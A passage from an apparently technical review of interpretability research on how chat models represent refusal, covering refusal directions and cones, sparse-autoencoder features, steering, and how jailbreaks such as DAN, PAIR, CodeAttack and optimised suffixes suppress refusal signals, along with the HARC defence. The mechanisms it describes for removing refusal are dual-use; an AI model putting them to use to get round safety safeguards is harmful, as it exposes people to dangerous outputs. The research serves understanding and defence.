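The selection rule searches for MLP layers after the attention layers, so the order in this table partly results from the rule. The boundaries are also unstable. When Weng and colleagues chose Llama's layers using 50 pairs of requests instead of 100, the MLP layers moved from 14–18 to 22–23. A claim that refusal happens in a particular block of layers should therefore specify the model, the template and the method used to find the block. It should also specify the token, because Kumar and Ahuja found that the tokens that matter change with depth.

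There is better evidence that the model decides in a sequence of stages than that it decides in a single place. A few heads or neurons can have large effects, but restoring very different sets of MLPs can undo the same change. Jailbreaks also start to differ from refused requests at different points. Some of the story and rewriting attacks already look harmless by the middle layers, while one suffix changed the most likely next word only near the last layer. With some other prompts, the model starts to refuse but abandons the refusal a few words later.

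## Whether refusal is one direction or many, and what steering can show

Removing a single direction from a chat model's activations stops it from refusing, and adding that direction makes it refuse even harmless requests, such as discussing yoga. This direction therefore controls refusal well, but several others might control it equally well, either through separate mechanisms or by feeding into the same one. A jailbreak could then reduce the activation along one direction and leave the others unchanged, and researchers who measured the wrong direction would miss the effect.

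### Searching for directions by their effects

The difference in means gives only one direction for each layer and token, so it can't reveal others. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for directions by their effects instead. They started from a random direction and improved it by gradient descent, the method used to train neural networks, with the model's weights fixed. They scored each direction on three criteria: ablating it should make the model answer harmful requests, adding it should make the model refuse harmless ones, and ablating it should leave answers to harmless requests unchanged.

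In Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models, ablating these directions removed refusal about as well as ablating the usual difference-in-means direction, with fewer side effects. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating the difference-in-means direction lowered the TruthfulQA score from 55.8% to 47.8%, while ablating the new direction lowered it only to 51.4%. The difference-in-means direction evidently includes something that isn't needed to produce refusal.

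Wollschläger and colleagues then looked for whole regions of directions that control refusal. They searched for $N$ basis directions $b_i$ at right angles to one another, such that every mixture with non-negative weights would also work:

$$\mathcal{R}_N = \Big\{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i b_i \;\Big|\; \lambda_i \ge 0\Big\} \setminus \{0\}.$$

A cone contains every direction that can be made by adding its basis directions together with non-negative weights. With two basis directions, it is the quarter of the plane between them. The weights can't be negative because the opposite of a refusal direction works against refusal. The researchers tested 256 random directions from each cone and found cones of up to five dimensions in every model. As the number of dimensions grew, the least effective directions in a cone became much weaker, but less so in larger models. This may be because larger models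 have more room for separate directions. Activations have 5,120 numbers in Qwen 2.5 14B and 1,536 in the 1.5B version.

A cone of directions that promote refusal could exist even if refusal had only one mechanism. Suppose refusal depended only on the diagonal direction $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. The two axes are perpendicular, but each has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the diagonal, so adding either one, or any direction between them, would promote refusal. Five perpendicular directions could each have a similarity of 0.45 with a single underlying direction. Adding one of these would then promote refusal less than adding one of the two axes, which fits the loss of effectiveness in larger cones.

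Another experiment gives some evidence that the directions have different effects. For each prompt, the researchers tried several directions from a four-dimensional cone in Gemma 2 2B and kept the most effective one. With only a few tries, this removed refusal more often than sampling the same number of answers with a single direction, so some directions seem to work better on some prompts than on others. With more tries, chance variation in the answers mattered more than the choice of direction.

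### Why right angles do not guarantee independence

If two directions $r$ and $v$ are at right angles, ablating $v$ leaves the projection onto $r$ unchanged. With $v$ scaled to length 1,

$$r \cdot \big(x - v(v \cdot x)\big) = r \cdot x \quad \text{when } r \cdot v = 0.$$

But this holds only at the layer where the ablation takes place. Later components can use the whole activation, so they can turn a change along $v$ into a change along $r$.

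Let $v$ be the first axis and $r$ the second, and suppose the next MLP adds to the second coordinate any amount by which the first exceeds 1. If a prompt's activation is $(3, 2)$, the MLP changes it to $(3, 4)$. Ablating $v$ first changes the activation to $(0, 2)$, and the MLP then adds nothing. The ablation therefore reduces the final projection onto $r$ from 4 to 2, even though $v$ and $r$ are perpendicular.

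Wollschläger and colleagues found this effect in real models. They searched for a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference in means, and ablating either of the two lowered the model's activation along the other in later layers. They therefore proposed a stricter condition, representational independence. Two directions $\lambda$ and $\mu$ meet it if ablating one leaves the activation's cosine similarity with the other unchanged at every layer $l$ under study:

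$$\cos\big(x^{(l)}, \lambda\big) = \cos\big(x^{(l)}_{\text{abl}(\mu)}, \lambda\big), \qquad \cos\big(x^{(l)}, \mu\big) = \cos\big(x^{(l)}_{\text{abl}(\lambda)}, \mu\big).$$

The researchers penalized violations of this condition in their search and still found several directions that removed refusal much better than random ones, although each new direction tended to be less effective. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating more of these directions together made harmful compliance more common, and ablating four together increased it more than ablating the difference in means. Ablating several differences in means from different layers brought no such gain.

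This is fairly good evidence that the directions contribute separately to refusal, but their effects may still combine later in the model. The penalty covered only the last token of harmful prompts, and two signals that don't affect each other could both feed an MLP that produces the refusal. The search also used the same target answers for every direction. The researchers had generated those answers with the difference in means, and they acknowledge that reusing them may have kept the search from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

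To test whether a prompt can affect one of these independent directions, the researchers optimised suffixes with an added reward for lowering the model's activation along it. The suffixes lowered it considerably and jailbroke the model 36% of the time, about as often as ablating the direction did. A jailbreak can therefore work through a signal that the usual direction doesn't capture. However, these suffixes were optimised to work this way, and ordinary ones may not.

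### One dimension is enough, but many directions will do

Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, asked how many directions are needed to control refusal. They call a behaviour $t$-dimensionally steerable if control improves as researchers use more directions, up to $t$, and then levels off. Control has to improve both when researchers add the directions to cause the behaviour and when they ablate them to stop it. An answer counts as a success only if it is also coherent.

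One study tested sets of one, two, three and five directions, found with three statistical methods, in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 3B. A single direction controlled safety refusals nearly as well as larger sets did. But no particular direction was necessary, and in Qwen several distinct ones worked about equally well. This is consistent with the existence of refusal cones, since one direction can be enough to control refusal even when a model has many that work.

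Refusals unrelated to safety were harder to control. In one test, a prompt asked about nuclear fission and fusion but also told the model to refuse every request. The safety directions did not fully capture this kind of refusal, and even five directions computed from ordinary refusals did not reliably control it.

These results do not show that ordinary refusal needs more than five dimensions. The researchers derived the safety directions from harmful and harmless prompts but the other directions from finished answers, so the two sets may differ for reasons unrelated to the kind of refusal. In Qwen, ablating three or more directions also began to make answers incoherent, which lowered the scores for larger sets of directions.

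### Refusals for different reasons

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a direction for each of 11 categories of request in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and an early Qwen 7B. Six categories concern safety or content policy, such as hate speech and help with crimes. Four contain requests the model can't properly fulfil because they are incomplete, have no definite answer, need an ability the model lacks or treat the model as a person. The last comes from XSTest, which tests whether models refuse too much.

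In Gemma, the cosine similarity between the refusal directions for different categories ranged from 0.92 for hate speech and crime to −0.06 for incomplete requests and XSTest. Directions from different samples of the same category had an average similarity of at least 0.95, so random variation doesn't explain the differences between categories. The directions for the safety categories were mostly similar to one another, as were those for the four categories of requests the model can't fulfil.

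Adding any of the directions at the highest strength nevertheless had much the same effect. Gemma refused 92% to 100% of the requests it should decline and 93% to 100% of harmless ones. Joad and colleagues conclude that the directions act as a single control knob for refusal. However, all directions look alike once the model refuses nearly everything. At 30% of the highest strength, Gemma refused 91% to 99% of the requests it should decline and 38% to 82% of harmless ones, depending on the direction. The researchers acknowledge that the directions differ at moderate strengths, although refusals of both kinds of request rise together in every case.

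The choice of direction also affected the reasons Gemma gave for refusing. When steered with the direction for requests that treat the model as a person, Gemma cited its own limitations in all 25 sampled refusals, even though the requests were harmful. When steered with the direction for incomplete requests, it treated the request as unclear in 76% of refusals. When asked how to steal money from an old lady, for example, it replied that it did not understand and needed more context. The pattern was weaker in Llama, where the direction for requests that treat the model as a person most often produced refusals on safety grounds.

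Ablation gave less uniform results. On a mixed set of requests the models normally refused, ablating any single category's direction removed at most 14% of refusals in Gemma and about 40% in Llama. In Qwen, the figure ranged from about 1% to more than 70%, depending on the category. The main results report that a direction drawn from all 11 categories removed 81% of refusals in Gemma, 70% in Llama and 87% in Qwen, which the researchers take as evidence of a shared core. But the appendix attributes the same three figures to directions drawn from prompts chosen in other ways. The direction from the plain mixture removed an average of 46% in Gemma, 38% in Llama and 35% in Qwen over five samples. The result can depend heavily on which prompts are used, since two sets from the same dataset gave directions that removed 2% and 76% of Gemma's refusals.

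Ablating a direction can suppress safety refusals but leave other kinds partly intact. In Gemma, ablating one direction reduced refusal in the safety-related categories to between 0% and 15%, but the model still refused 34% to 45% of the requests it couldn't properly fulfil. At least some of those refusals must depend on other signals.

### Not knowing and not being willing

The categories in that study also differ in topic and wording. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, removed much of this difference by writing 213 groups of four matched prompts. In one group, the first prompt might ask for the phone number of someone who doesn't exist, and the second for the number of a real person whose privacy the model should protect. The other two are near-copies that the model can answer. The researchers kept a group only if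 all six models they tested refused the first two prompts and answered the others. The six were Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, each with and without extra training in both kinds of refusal.

For each kind of refusal, they averaged the difference between the refused prompts and their matched controls. At the layer where the two resulting directions were most alike, their cosine similarity was 0.70 to 0.79. The researchers also report that 0.92 to 0.95 of each direction, scaled to length 1, lies along the line midway between them. This sounds like stronger evidence, but it follows from the first figure. If the similarity is $c$, the share along the midpoint is

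$$\sqrt{\frac{1+c}{2}},$$

which is 0.92 when $c$ is 0.70, and still 0.71 when the directions are perpendicular. The cosine similarity is therefore the better guide, and it shows a large but incomplete overlap.

The overlap is also lopsided. A probe trained to separate safety refusals from their controls was right 81% to 86% of the time on knowledge refusals, but one trained on knowledge refusals was right only 58% to 63% of the time on safety refusals, where guessing would give 50%. Son and colleagues suggest that safety refusals rely more on the shared signal, while knowledge refusals also depend on a separate assessment of whether the question can be answered.

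The researchers call their account "commit-then-specify" because the model first commits to refusing, and the last layers then specify the reason. The part of the knowledge direction not shared with safety refusals was barely visible until the final layers. There, the difference between the two directions separated words such as "presently" from words such as "illegal" and "privacy". The order is less certain than the name suggests. The lopsided transfer between probes was already present in early layers, so those layers must also contain some information about the reason. Vectors in the residual stream also tend to grow longer with depth, and the researchers did not rescale them for this measurement, which may exaggerate the late separation.

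The study did not use jailbreaks, but it suggests a way to test which part of refusal a jailbreak affects. The test is to add the jailbreak text to a question about a fictional person. If the jailbreak weakens the shared signal, the model should become more likely to invent an answer. If it affects only the safety part, the model should still decline to answer.

### Features behind the directions

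Joad and colleagues looked for what these different directions have in common by applying sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to the activations just before the answer. They ranked features by how much more often they were active on refused requests than on harmless requests that the model answered. Steering with the average of a category's top ten features again raised refusals of both harmful and harmless requests. Randomly chosen features had much weaker effects.

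The researchers found a large core of features shared by all categories and a tail of features specific to one or a few. At layer 20 of Gemma, 893 features were among the top 1,000 in all 11 categories. The size of this core is uncertain because ten of the categories used the same pool of harmless prompts, which makes their rankings more alike, and because a list of 1,000 may include many features that are rarely active at that token. The features' names also depend on the data. In the combined data, one feature seemed to represent requests to write harmful public messages, but in one category it seemed to represent requests for unsupported kinds of media.

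Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how features affect one another in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each of seven kinds of harmful request, they selected features close to the refusal direction and estimated which most affected the first word of the answer. They called features "refusal features" if they appeared for all seven kinds, and "harm features" otherwise. Suppressing the harm features reduced the activity of the refusal features by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama. Suppressing a random set of features 100 times as large reduced it by 5% and 19%.

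These results support the sequence in the third view, where recognising harm leads to refusal. But the labels depend mainly on how widely a feature is shared across kinds of request, so a harm signal common to all of them would be labelled a refusal feature. The initial selection also left out any harm features that don't point along the refusal direction.

To study jailbreaks, the researchers used requests rewritten to look harmless. They had GPT-4o turn each one back into a plain request, kept the cases where the model then refused, and measured how much less active the features were in the jailbreak version than in the plain one.

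| Model | Refusal features, jailbreak succeeded | Refusal features, jailbreak failed | Harm features, jailbreak succeeded | Harm features, jailbreak failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 73% | 18% | 49% | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40% | 10% | 10% | 5% |

In both models, refusal features dropped about four times as much when the jailbreak succeeded as when it failed. Harm features hardly changed in Llama, which fits the view that the model detects the harm but does not act on it. In Gemma they also fell considerably, so jailbreaks may work there partly by disguising the harm. Yeo and colleagues trace the large drops in Gemma mainly to the end-of-prompt tokens, where the features may reflect the coming answer as much as the request. These measurements come from real attacks, so they are more relevant to jailbreaks than steering on plain requests is, but they are still only correlations.

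### Features that become active when others are removed

If refusal has backups, removing the features that are active during an ordinary refusal may not stop it. In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025) report such backups in the same two models. For 861 harmful requests, they searched for small sets of SAE features whose ablation made the model comply. They found such sets for about 70% of the requests in Llama and 33% in Gemma.

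Many features in these sets were inactive on the requests where they seemed to matter. When the researchers ablated only the active ones, the number of successful jailbreaks fell from about 600 to 372 in Llama and from about 280 to 103 in Gemma. Removing the active features apparently caused the inactive ones to switch on and maintain the refusal, which the researchers call a hydra effect. Ablating the same number of randomly chosen active features produced no jailbreaks in Llama and five in Gemma.

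It is less clear that the silent features are backup detectors of harm. In Llama, 74% of them became active on system tokens, almost always on the token that marks the start of the text. The request comes after that token, so activation there can't contain information about it. The features may instead compensate more generally for the disturbance caused by the ablation. Yeo and colleagues, whose team overlaps with this one, excluded that token from their analysis because its activations were abnormally large and uninformative.

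In Gemma, the silent features became active on a wider range of tokens. Strengthening them at the start of a harmless prompt made the model call meditation harmful or refuse to discuss it, so at least some of them can influence refusal. In Llama, a similar change produced garbled text containing the word "no".

SAEs also have limits. Prakash and colleagues cite a finding that two SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points share only about 30% of their features. When people judged which kinds of harm a feature represented, their answers matched its measured activity only 13% of the time. The evidence that backups exist is therefore stronger than the evidence about what they are. None of these experiments used a jailbreak prompt, so they don't show whether an attack ever activates the backups.

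### Different vectors, the same route

Two steering vectors can point in different directions and still depend on the same later computation. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, compared the difference-in-means vector with two vectors found by training, all applied at the same layer of Gemma 2 2B or Llama 3.2 3B. The cosine similarities between these vectors were only 0.10 to 0.42. For each vector, the researchers traced which connections between attention heads, MLPs and the output carried its effect.

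For each of the three vectors, about a tenth of the connections carried at least 85% of the effect, and these sets overlapped by about 90% or more. A set found with one vector also carried most of the effect of the others, while random sets twice as large carried less than 10%. Finding a new refusal direction therefore doesn't always mean finding a new mechanism. The three vectors were not chosen to be representationally independent, though, so directions that are independent might still work through separate mechanisms.

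Cheng and colleagues also found that steering hardly depends on changing where the model attends. When they held all attention weights at their unsteered values, steering became only 8.83% less effective on average. By contrast, Ben-Tov and colleagues made nearly all of their optimised suffixes fail by blocking attention from the end-of-prompt tokens to the suffix. A steering vector can therefore produce the same result as a suffix without the attention step that the suffix depends on.

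Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, explain mathematically why the output can't identify a unique vector. For a small push, let the matrix $J$ describe how a change in activation changes the scores of the next tokens. If $v_0$ is a change that these scores ignore, then $Jv_0 = 0$ and

$$J(v + v_0) = Jv.$$

The vectors $v$ and $v + v_0$ have the same effect, even though they may point in very different directions. For example, if only the first coordinate affects the output, $(2, 0)$ and $(2, 5)$ are interchangeable, although their cosine similarity is only 0.37. Anyone interpreting the second vector would mostly be interpreting a coordinate that has no effect on the output.

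Their experiments on traits such as politeness and sentiment support this less strongly than the argument itself does. In Llama, two sentiment vectors had similar effects although they pointed in partly opposite directions (cosine similarity −0.54). The simplest explanation may be that neither vector changed sentiment much.

### Finding the direction a jailbreak uses

Suppose a model has two independent refusal signals and refuses when their sum is at least 6. A plain request produces the activation $(4, 3)$, a sum of 7, so the model refuses. A jailbreak lowers only the first signal, giving $(1, 3)$, a sum of 4, so the model complies. Adding 3 to either signal brings the sum back to 7 and restores the refusal, so steering works equally well along both directions even though the jailbreak lowered only the first signal.

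Four controls help to tell such cases apart:

- **Random directions.** Random vectors also stopped some of the jailbreaks that Ball and colleagues tested, so researchers should compare their direction with random ones of the same length. Other known refusal directions make an even better comparison, because they show whether the chosen one has any special role.
- **Held-out prompts.** Researchers should choose the direction, layer and strength on one set of prompts and test them on another, ideally with other types of attack. Yeo and colleagues selected the features for their main ablation test on the same requests they used to evaluate it, which suits a search for causes but says little about how well the features generalise.
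- **Harmless requests.** Steering should restore refusal to a jailbreak without making the model refuse matched harmless prompts. The reverse problem also occurs. *Steering Externalities* (2026) reports that steering models towards compliance or JSON, a data format, made them refuse fewer harmful requests. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) links such changes to a partial overlap with the refusal direction.
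- **Patching from real attacks.** Researchers should measure how much the jailbreak changes each candidate direction and restore only that amount. Copying the same change into a plain request then tests whether it is enough to cause compliance.

For a candidate direction $\hat{r}_k$ of length 1, the restored activation is

$$x' = x_{\text{jailbreak}} + \hat{r}_k\big(\hat{r}_k \cdot (x_{\text{plain}} - x_{\text{jailbreak}})\big).$$

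In the example, this adds 3 to the first signal and nothing to the second, so only restoring the first brings back the refusal. The test is harder to interpret when candidate directions overlap, because restoring one partly restores another. Using representationally independent directions reduces this problem. Backups can also hide a signal's role in the opposite test, which lowers the signal in a plain request. If lowering it switches on a backup signal, the model may still refuse, even though a jailbreak that suppresses both would need to lower the first.

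## Whether one explanation fits all attacks

Jailbreaks that look very different to a person, such as a persona, a reworded request and a request hidden in code, could all change the same thing inside a model. Two results suggest a shared mechanism. Restoring the refusal signal stopped all four attacks that Yu and colleagues tried, and a vector that Ball and colleagues took from one type of jailbreak usually stopped other types too.

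They don't prove one, because a late change in a sequence of steps can undo many different earlier changes. Suppose a model refuses when

$$s = g h - c$$

is above 2. Here $h$ is the strength of the harm signal, $g$ is how strongly that signal feeds into refusal, and $c$ is a competing pull towards answering. A plain harmful request has $h = 4$, $g = 1$ and $c = 0$, so $s = 4$ and the model refuses. One jailbreak lowers $h$ to 1, another lowers $g$ to 0.25, and another raises $c$ to 3. In each case $s$ falls to 1 and the model complies, and adding 3 to $s$ brings the refusal back. To tell these jailbreaks apart, researchers have to measure the earlier quantities separately.

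### Three attacks on two axes

In *HARC*, published in July 2026, Chua, Wu and colleagues did this for three attacks on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. DAN gives the model a persona that has no rules, PAIR rewrites the request, and CodeAttack hides the request in a code-completion task. The researchers used 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts to find the two directions. As Zhao and colleagues did, they took the harm direction from the last token of the request and the refusal direction from the end of the prompt. They then measured where successful jailbreaks fell along each direction. The table shows the pattern at layer 27 of Llama.

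| Prompt | Harm signal | Refusal signal |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | High | High |
| Harmless request | Low | Low |
| DAN | High | Low |
| PAIR | Lower than for harmless requests | High |
| CodeAttack | Low | Low |

DAN prompts activated the harm direction from about layer 12 to layer 28, which fits the view that the model detects the harm but does not act on it. CodeAttack prompts stayed near zero on that direction in every layer, which fits the view that the model never detects the harm.

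PAIR is harder to explain. It pushed the harm signal below zero in nearly all layers, which the researchers attribute to rewrites that resemble educational questions. But the model complied even though the refusal signal was active. This contradicts the paper's summary, which lists suppression of the refusal direction as a feature of successful attacks. Something else may have outweighed the refusal signal, or the direction may not capture what determines the model's answer to these prompts. The study includes no experiment to distinguish between these explanations.

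In Qwen, DAN and PAIR prompts both had moderate to high scores on both axes, with DAN closer to plain harmful requests. Only CodeAttack had the same position in both models, overlapping with harmless prompts. The clear division into three patterns may therefore be specific to Llama.

*HARC* also seems to conflict with *JailbreakLens*, where a probe still classified PAIR prompts as harmful in the last layers of Llama 2 7B. That probe may have been detecting an upcoming refusal instead of harmfulness. When *JailbreakLens* translated the directions behind its probes into words, two of the three probe types gave "cannot", "I" and, in one case, "Sorry" at the harmful end, and "Sure" and "certain" at the safe end. These are the opening words of refusals and agreements, though *JailbreakLens* took them as confirmation that the probes had found a safety concept. If the probe was detecting refusal,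 the two studies agree, since *HARC* also found the refusal signal active under PAIR.

### Signals that return during the answer

Chua and colleagues then looked for harm and refusal in the answer itself. They averaged activations over the first 32 tokens of harmful answers, harmless answers and refusals, and computed two more directions:

$$v_{\text{harm}}^{\text{resp}} \propto \bar{h}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{h}_{\text{harmless}}, \qquad v_{\text{ref}}^{\text{resp}} \propto \bar{h}_{\text{refusal}} - \bar{h}_{\text{harmful}}.$$

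The models normally refuse the harmful requests, so the researchers ablated the refusal direction to obtain harmful answers.

These two directions and the two from the prompt overlap heavily at layer 12 of Llama. By layer 27, the two harm directions are similar to each other, as are the two refusal directions, but harm and refusal are much less alike. They are less separate in Qwen, where the harm and refusal directions in the answer have a cosine similarity of 0.69 at layer 27, compared with 0.27 in Llama. Qwen's scores along these two directions are therefore far from independent.

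Both signals returned once the models began to answer. Under DAN and PAIR they rose to about the level seen in ordinary harmful answers, even though one had been low in Llama at the end of the prompt. Under CodeAttack they rose only partway, and the refusal signal was negative in Llama's late layers. The researchers conclude that the model detects harmful content as it writes it, but too late to change the course of the answer. This fits Qi and colleagues' finding that safety training mostly affects the first few words of an answer.

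The return of the harm signal is better supported than that of the refusal signal, although part of it may reflect the harmful words already in the text. The refusal signal is harder to interpret. Its direction points from harmful answers towards refusals, so harmful answers should on average score low on it. The researchers plotted each group at the token where its signal peaked, which shows that the signal appeared at some point but not that it lasted, and a brief peak may not be an attempt to refuse.

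### Training the two signals to rise together

If jailbreaks work by separating harm from refusal, a model in which the two rise together should be harder to jailbreak. Chua and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning the models. Let $p_{\text{harm}}$ be the cosine similarity between the activation at the end of the request and the harm direction, and $p_{\text{ref}}$ the same for refusal at the end of the prompt. On harmful requests, training reduces

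$$L = \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{ref}}),$$

with $m$ set to 0.5. If a request has a harm score of 0.6 and a refusal score of 0.1, the first term is 0 and the second is 0.4, so training raises the refusal score. On harmless requests, the method penalises any positive score on either axis. It applies the same penalties to the answer. Two further terms teach the model to write refusals to harmful requests and keep its answers to harmless ones close to those of the original model.

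The table compares the result with ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. The attack scores are a judge's ratings from 1 to 5, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, not success rates as the paper calls them. A score of 0.25 could mean that a quarter of the answers were fully harmful or that every answer was slightly harmful. The last column gives the share of harmless XSTest requests that the model refused.

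| Model | Training | PAIR | Persuasion | DeepInception | CodeAttack | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Original | 0.470 | 0.655 | 0.245 | 0.350 | 10.9% |
| | Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.047 | 0.037 | 0.090 | 0.455 | 23.9% |
| | *HARC* | 0.060 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.290 | 3.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Original | 0.748 | 0.728 | 0.637 | 0.417 | 9.1% |
| | Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.157 | 0.275 | 0.090 | 0.505 | 33.9% |
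| | *HARC* | 0.140 | 0.040 | 0.010 | 0.340 | 2.6% |

Averaged over the four attacks, the attack score fell from 0.430 to 0.092 in Llama and from 0.632 to 0.133 in Qwen. Average performance on five tests of general ability hardly changed. Some other methods lowered the attack scores further but had serious side effects. RepBend, for example, cut Qwen's average to 0.019 but made the model refuse every harmless XSTest request.

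Much of the gain, however, came from parts of the training other than the penalties on the harm and refusal directions. The researchers also trained versions without these penalties, keeping only the practice at refusing and the term that protects harmless answers. On three of the attacks, this lowered Llama's average score from 0.492 to 0.233, and the full method lowered it to 0.120. Qwen's score fell from 0.631 to 0.400 without the penalties and to 0.173 with them. The penalties therefore account for about 30% of the improvement in Llama and half of it in Qwen.

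That part of the gain is still evidence that the directions matter, but it is less specific than the method's name suggests. The formula adds two separate penalties, and a model could satisfy both by strengthening each signal on its own. The harm and refusal directions did become more alike in the trained layers, but the test can't show whether the models became more robust because of a stronger connection or stronger individual signals.

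The researchers also didn't report how often the retrained models complied with DAN prompts, the most relevant attack because it is the clearest case of harm without refusal. Training did move the activations for DAN prompts towards those for plain harmful requests.

CodeAttack was the most effective of the four attacks on both retrained models, though not on the originals. Its activations stayed close to those of harmless prompts after training, which the researchers attribute to there being no harm signal to strengthen. If so, training on the answer should help most, because some harm signal appears there. It did in Llama, where penalties on the answer alone gave a CodeAttack score of 0.220, compared with 0.270 for penalties on the prompt alone. In Qwen the order was reversed, with 0.330 for the answer and 0.270 for the prompt, so the explanation may be right for Llama but doesn't account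 for both models.

The method has other drawbacks. On CoCoNot, another test of excessive refusal, it raised the share of harmless requests that the larger Qwen 2.5 72B refused from 2.7% to 14.8%. Someone with access to the weights can undo the protection with a little further training, and more easily than they could undo the protection from methods that change the activations more broadly. Chua and colleagues did not test attacks designed to defeat the method.

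### Predicting success for an unseen attack

Three attacks are too few to establish how many mechanisms there are. In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) compared 35 attack methods on the same 300 harmful requests. Their reported total of 10,800 attempts probably includes the 300 requests without an attack, since 35 times 300 is 10,500.

They ran these prompts on five open models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families and used the HarmBench classifier to label the answers. Most methods rarely worked, with a median success rate of 2% to 4% in the Gemma and Llama models, 10% in Qwen and 26% in the Mistral model, which had no explicit safety training. The best method also varied by model. A Developer Mode prompt, which tells the model it is running in a special mode without restrictions, had the highest success rate on Llama 3.1 8B, at 40%,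 while a prompt that dictates the start of the answer had the highest on Llama 3.2 3B, at only 14%.

Kirch and colleagues then trained probes to predict whether a jailbreak would succeed, using activations at the last token of the prompt, averaged over all layers. Most of the probes described earlier detect whether a request is harmful. Every prompt in this dataset is harmful, so the probe has to rely on differences between the attacks that work and those that don't. The researchers tested a linear probe and two non-linear ones, a small MLP and a small transformer. Half of the examples were successful jailbreaks, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

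The probes were right more than 80% of the time on new prompts from attack methods in their training data for the two Llama models and the Mistral model, and at least 70% of the time for the other two. The researchers then left each of the ten most successful methods out of training in turn. Mean accuracy on the omitted method was typically below 70%. Only a few probes exceeded 80%, and many did worse than guessing. The Mistral model was again the exception, with consistently better results.

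Kirch and colleagues conclude that different jailbreak methods exploit different features of the prompt, and that these features are partly non-linear. If every jailbreak worked the same way, a probe trained to detect successful jailbreaks from nine methods should also detect those from a tenth.

A simpler explanation for the poor transfer is that the methods differ so much in how often they work that a probe can predict success by recognising the method. Suppose one method succeeds 90% of the time and another 10%, with equally many prompts of each. A probe that only tells the two apart will be right 90% of the time without detecting anything about why either works. It will have no useful rule for a new method, and can do worse than chance if the new prompts resemble those of a method that usually fails. We would expect poor transfer if there were several mechanisms, but also if there were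 one mechanism and the probe had learned to identify prompt styles.

A fairer test would be whether the probe can separate successful attacks from failed ones within a single method, where style does little to distinguish them. Accuracy may also make the problem look worse than it is, as it did for harm probes.

Kirch and colleagues also used the probes to change the models' behaviour. For the linear probe, they added or subtracted its direction in a middle layer. For the non-linear ones, they adjusted the activations step by step until the probe's prediction changed. They tested this on 100 plain harmful requests from another collection and kept only settings that barely changed performance on a general knowledge test. Shifting the activations towards what the probe classified as a successful jailbreak nearly doubled harmful answers, and shifting them the other way reduced them. The MLP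 probe had larger effects than the linear one in both directions.

The researchers take this as evidence that the non-linear features affect the answer. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because the MLP method can change each activation differently while the linear method applies the same shift to all of them. The result also weakens the case for entirely separate mechanisms. The probes were trained on jailbreaks but could also steer the model's responses to requests without one, so at least some of what they learned was general. The researchers acknowledge that universal features may exist that their probes missed.

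### Explaining one jailbreak at a time

Grouping prompts by attack method assumes that prompts from one method work alike. This is doubtful for PAIR, which writes a new prompt for each request. One prompt may read like a history question and another like a safety exercise, so an average over PAIR prompts might not describe how either one affects the model.

Kumar and Ahuja try to explain jailbreaks one at a time. They argue that a strategy may strengthen one concept and weaken another, and may work for requests about violence but not for requests about hacking. Their method, LOCA (May 2026), takes a successful jailbreak and the plain request that the model refused, and searches one layer for the fewest changes that make the jailbreak fail. The test prompts came from the collection by Kirch and colleagues.

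Each change sets the activation along one SAE feature, at one token of the jailbreak, to its value at the matching token of the plain request. LOCA repeats or skips tokens of the plain request to make the two requests the same length, and pairs the end-of-prompt tokens directly.

The number of possible patches is enormous. One prompt in the study has more than 600 tokens and its SAE has over 125,000 features, which gives about 80 million combinations. LOCA estimates the effect of each instead of trying them all. Let $D$ be the KL divergence between the first-token probabilities of the plain request and those of the jailbreak. For token $i$ and feature direction $v$, the estimated change in $D$ is

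$$d(i, v) = \big(\nabla_{h_i} D \cdot v\big)\,\big((h_i^{\text{plain}} - h_i^{\text{jailbreak}}) \cdot v\big).$$

The first factor is how quickly the gap between the two predictions changes as the activation moves along the feature, and the second is how far the patch would move the activation. A feature with a slope of $-0.5$ and a distance of 2 has an estimated effect of $-1.0$. One with a steeper slope of $-2$ but a distance of 0.3 has an estimated effect of $-0.6$, so LOCA picks the first feature. It then applies the patch, reruns the model, recomputes all the estimates and picks the next feature.

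Recomputing matters because one patch can change the effect of another. The estimates were fairly good, with a correlation of 0.81 between predicted and actual changes over 28,000 patches. They were least accurate in layer 3 of Llama, the earliest layer tested, where the most computation follows a patch.

In Llama 3.1 8B, LOCA restored the first token of the refusal with about six patches on average, and in layer 7 it succeeded for every jailbreak tested. Other models required more patches and later layers: about 12 patches by layer 10 of Gemma 2 2B, 10 by layer 22 of Qwen3 8B, and 9 in the later layers of Gemma 3 27B. Two earlier methods, one from Yeo and colleagues, usually failed even after 20 patches.

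The earlier methods average their estimates over all tokens and choose every feature at the start. LOCA performed worse when Kumar and Ahuja removed its token-specific estimates and repeated recomputation, so both help. But the comparison with the earlier methods gives LOCA an advantage, because Yeo and colleagues designed their method to find features that matter for refusal in general, and Kumar and Ahuja had to adapt it to single prompts. LOCA also directly reduces a difference in first-token probabilities, which is close to what the main metrics measure.

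### Where the changes fall

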